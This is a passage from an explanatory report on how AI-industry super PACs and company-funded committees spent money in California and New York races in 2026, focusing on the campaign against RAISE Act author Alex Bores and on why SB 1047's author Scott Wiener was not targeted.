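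Meta's money is easier to follow in another committee, California Leads. Meta and Google each gave it $5 million in 2025, and the only other donor that year was SV Angel, the venture capital firm of Ron Conway, who opposed SB 1047. Political operatives including Nathan Click, a longtime Newsom adviser, run the committee. They say the companies do not choose the candidates or shape the strategy, according to *'Woke up the sleeping giant'* (2026).

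California Leads spent $17 million in 2026 supporting moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent another $24 million doing the same. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that the two groups accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races. Almost all the candidates the new technology-backed groups favoured won, and at least nine business-backed Democrats will serve in the legislature.

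One winner was Mark Pulido, a city councilmember in Cerritos. His Democratic opponent for an Assembly seat, the labour leader Ada Briceño, had the state party's endorsement and a solid lead in internal polling. Between 9 April and the 2 June primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño blames the money for her defeat, and given those numbers she may well be right. *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that a Meta-funded committee supported Annalisa Perea of Fresno, another winner.

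The success rate somewhat overstates the donors' influence. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that analysts think the groups won mostly by backing Democrats in safely Democratic districts. Money there could change which Democrat won, but it did not have to win over hostile voters. In one such contest, the union-backed Jackie Elward beat an opponent backed by nearly $4 million from a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires, none of it from Meta.

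The choice of opponents points to unions more than to SB 1047 as the motive. Briceño had never sat in the legislature and so had not voted on SB 1047. Wolffe (2026), in *California's legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test*, noted that California Leads and Grow California both say they hope to counter organised labour. That aim overlaps with opposing AI regulation, because unions want limits on AI at work and legislators who owe their seats to unions are more likely to vote for those limits. But such limits are the subject of bills like SB 7, whereas SB 1047 concerned catastrophic risk.

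There is no reported case of Meta spending against a legislator for having supported SB 1047. Wiener was running for Congress, and Meta's committee was limited to state races. Most members of both houses had voted for the bill, so the 20 incumbents Meta gave money to in August 2025 almost certainly included some who had supported it.

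## The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was the only candidate for Congress that Leading the Future spent money to defeat in 2026. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill that had much in common with SB 1047. If the network was continuing the fight over SB 1047, this race should provide the best evidence of it.

### The RAISE Act

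Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in March 2025, about five months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the New York legislature passed it that June. The bill required covered companies to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

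Bores's New York bill in effect kept the core of SB 1047, with the same release ban, deadline and central term. But it left out some of the parts that opponents had attacked hardest, such as the requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended |
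|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train the largest models | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

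The July 2026 CNBC article posted by Rep. Lieu's office says Hochul's changes weakened the reporting requirements and penalties and brought the law closer to California's. The changes also removed much of what the bill had shared with SB 1047.

### Why the network chose Bores

Leading the Future launched before Bores ran for Congress, so it was not founded to keep him out. Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement on 2 September 2025, a week after the launch, and Bores entered the race for Nadler's Manhattan seat in October. In November the network named Bores as its first target. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the RAISE Act ideological and said it would hold back the whole country in AI. They also described it as an example of the patchwork of state laws they had complained about at the launch.

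Bores replied that he would forward the threat to his constituents. He made it a theme of his campaign, arguing that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI.

Hochul had not yet decided what to do with the bill when the network announced its campaign, so the threat may have been meant to influence officials in Albany as well as Manhattan voters. She obtained a weaker law the next month. But companies had been lobbying against the bill long before the announcement, and there is no evidence that the threat to Bores influenced her.

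The network later said it supported the amended RAISE Act, which was similar to SB 53. According to CNBC, it still opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive version. That version had SB 1047's release ban and much larger penalties than the amended act, so the network's opposition to Bores is probably the best evidence of a link to SB 1047.

On a more cynical reading, the network picked Bores before the amendments and gave up little by supporting a law that had already been enacted. Its support also let Vlasto answer the charge that his group opposed all state regulation.

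### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, in late 2025. It supports stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state AI laws, although Carson told CNBC he could accept an override as part of a comprehensive federal law. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both.

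Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, and a spokesman told CNBC that the money was for educating the public about AI policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Axios found that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given that super PAC more than $2 million.

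Anthropic's condition makes it harder to tell who paid for the campaign to elect Bores. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC, about as much in total as it spent on Bores. If those transfers paid for that spending, three-quarters of it came through a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors, and none of that share should have come from Anthropic's restricted gift. But the restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections.

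Public First said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Much of that sum, like much of what Leading the Future has announced, cannot be checked against public records.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary, on 23 June 2026, effectively decided the seat. Bores's main rival was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had once worked for Nadler and had his endorsement as well as Hochul's. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican and a critic of President Trump.

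Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Its most prominent advertisements tied him to the data company Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency, and not to AI regulation. Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and says he left because it renewed its contract with the agency. Bloomberg later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. The attack was odd for a network whose announced backers included Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, but Fairshake had also attacked Katie Porter on matters unrelated to its industry.

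Jobs and Democracy spent about $13.2 million supporting Bores. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, 42% of all their primary spending. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen also supported Bores, to offset the attacks. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally that Larsen's group and the Anthropic-linked committees spent around $18 million for Bores. His rivals used this support against him too, saying he would be a puppet of the crypto industry.

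AI money was only part of the outside spending. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, count more than $39 million from outside groups, or about $360 for every vote cast. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million of that to a super PAC supporting Lasher, his former aide. Bloomberg's money and Think Big's add up to about $18 million against Bores, roughly the same as the amount supporting him.

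Lasher won by 41,940 votes to 37,637. The polls were inconsistent, and several came from Democratic firms, but they showed both men rising from far behind.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 4–9 February | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| GQR, 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Hart Research, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Honan Strategy Group, 16–22 April | 19% | 28% | 20% |
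| Hart Research, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Emerson College, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Result, 23 June | 35% | 39% | 11% |

A later poll for AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, had Lasher leading Bores by 32% to 21% among likely voters aged 50 and over. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district, so the poll probably understated his overall support.

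The attacks did not stop Bores from gaining support. They could still have caused his defeat, since he would have won if about 2,200 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. But his narrow loss also has good local explanations. Lasher had the endorsements and a strong base on the Upper West Side, and he won many precincts on the Upper East Side, part of which Bores represents in the Assembly.

It is quite possible that Bores would have done worse if Leading the Future had ignored him, though nobody can show this from the polls. He was at about 10% in some polls in February. Without the attacks, he would have avoided $8.1 million in hostile advertising, but he would also have gone without much of the publicity and probably much of the $18 million.

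His defeat also did little to advance the network's policy goals. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety himself, and when an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy they disagreed on, he could not. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### Did the strategy work?

Leading the Future's record looks excellent by number of wins alone. By early July, according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. White calculated on election night, in *Election results*, that crypto and AI spenders together had got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats.

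Most of those candidates would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much safe races can inflate a win rate. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A safe candidate's victory is not evidence that the network can end a career, though giving to that candidate can still buy goodwill.

The campaign against Bores was the one real test of whether the super PAC network could deter politicians from supporting AI regulation. In *Failing the Future*, an essay written before the primary, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht called him a poor target. Bores was likeable, and many people in the industry could accept his proposals. The attacks also raised his profile and brought him donations. Leicht acknowledged that Bores might lose, and that supporters of AI safety had an interest in exaggerating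 the backlash. But he argued that deterrence requires a defeat nobody can explain away, and warned that the network was funding "an incubator for pro-regulation martyrs". If the effect of the money remained in dispute, other moderates might conclude that a fight with the industry brings free publicity and a rich ally.

Leicht's argument still holds up fairly well after Bores's defeat, since people are indeed still arguing about its cause. He also asked whether the industry would be better off with whoever replaced Bores. He thought a typical Democrat from a safe seat might be much more hostile to AI by 2028.

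In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) gave a different explanation for the same failure. She argued that Fairshake succeeded because few voters care about crypto, so a politician gained nothing by standing up to it, whereas voters were starting to care a great deal about AI. She called the network "a bet against AI's own importance". Her article came out the day before Bores lost, and its headline looks premature for that race. City & State listed OpenAI among the winners on primary night. But Piper's argument is about whether politicians will be afraid to regulate AI, and Bores's four-point loss to another supporter of AI safety is weak evidence that they will be.

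Bores took a similar view of his own race. According to Bot Mutiny, he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The networks were more cautious after June. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It finished with just over $20 million unspent. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

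Among the competitive races in November, the network spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan reports that two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting her. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had also spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in her primary in North Carolina's 1st district, and she lost the general election. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the pro-AI committees struggled to turn their money into victories.

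White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found the morning after the election that crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. This widely quoted result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to defeat in 2024. Brown won and will return to the Senate, which is bad news for anyone copying Fairshake.

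Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had losses too. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, win his primary, and he then lost the general election. Stan notes that in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress that night, which explains the Republican losses better than anything either network did.

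### Why not Scott Wiener?

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress in the same elections. He and Bores had both declared by the end of October 2025, so Leading the Future could have picked either or both when it announced its first target in November.

It did not spend against Wiener, and no other industry super PAC is reported to have done so. Meta's committees were limited to state races. Public First spent about $3.5 million supporting Wiener.

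Wiener was running for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, and his opponent in November was another Democrat, city supervisor Connie Chan. Gilman and Zhou's *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race* (2026) reported that he led 57% to 43% in the first count. CBS News later projected him as the winner in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, had endorsed Chan, but there is no sign that her opposition to the bill was the reason.

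The committee spent $8 million against Bores, a New York legislator who had no part in SB 1047, and ignored Wiener, who wrote it. Revenge for the bill is therefore an unlikely motive, though there were also practical reasons not to oppose Wiener. He had represented San Francisco in the State Senate for years and would have been difficult to beat, while Bores was little known. Chan was generally to Wiener's left, so a donor who wanted lighter regulation had little reason to prefer her. Ron Conway, one of the network's backers, had previously supported Wiener.

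These reasons make Wiener's case weaker evidence than it first appears, because a network that resented him might still have decided not to waste its money. But they also show that the network wanted to make an example of someone it could beat while other states were considering similar bills. Wiener had already accepted a milder law, SB 53, while Bores's stronger bill was still on Hochul's desk in November 2025.
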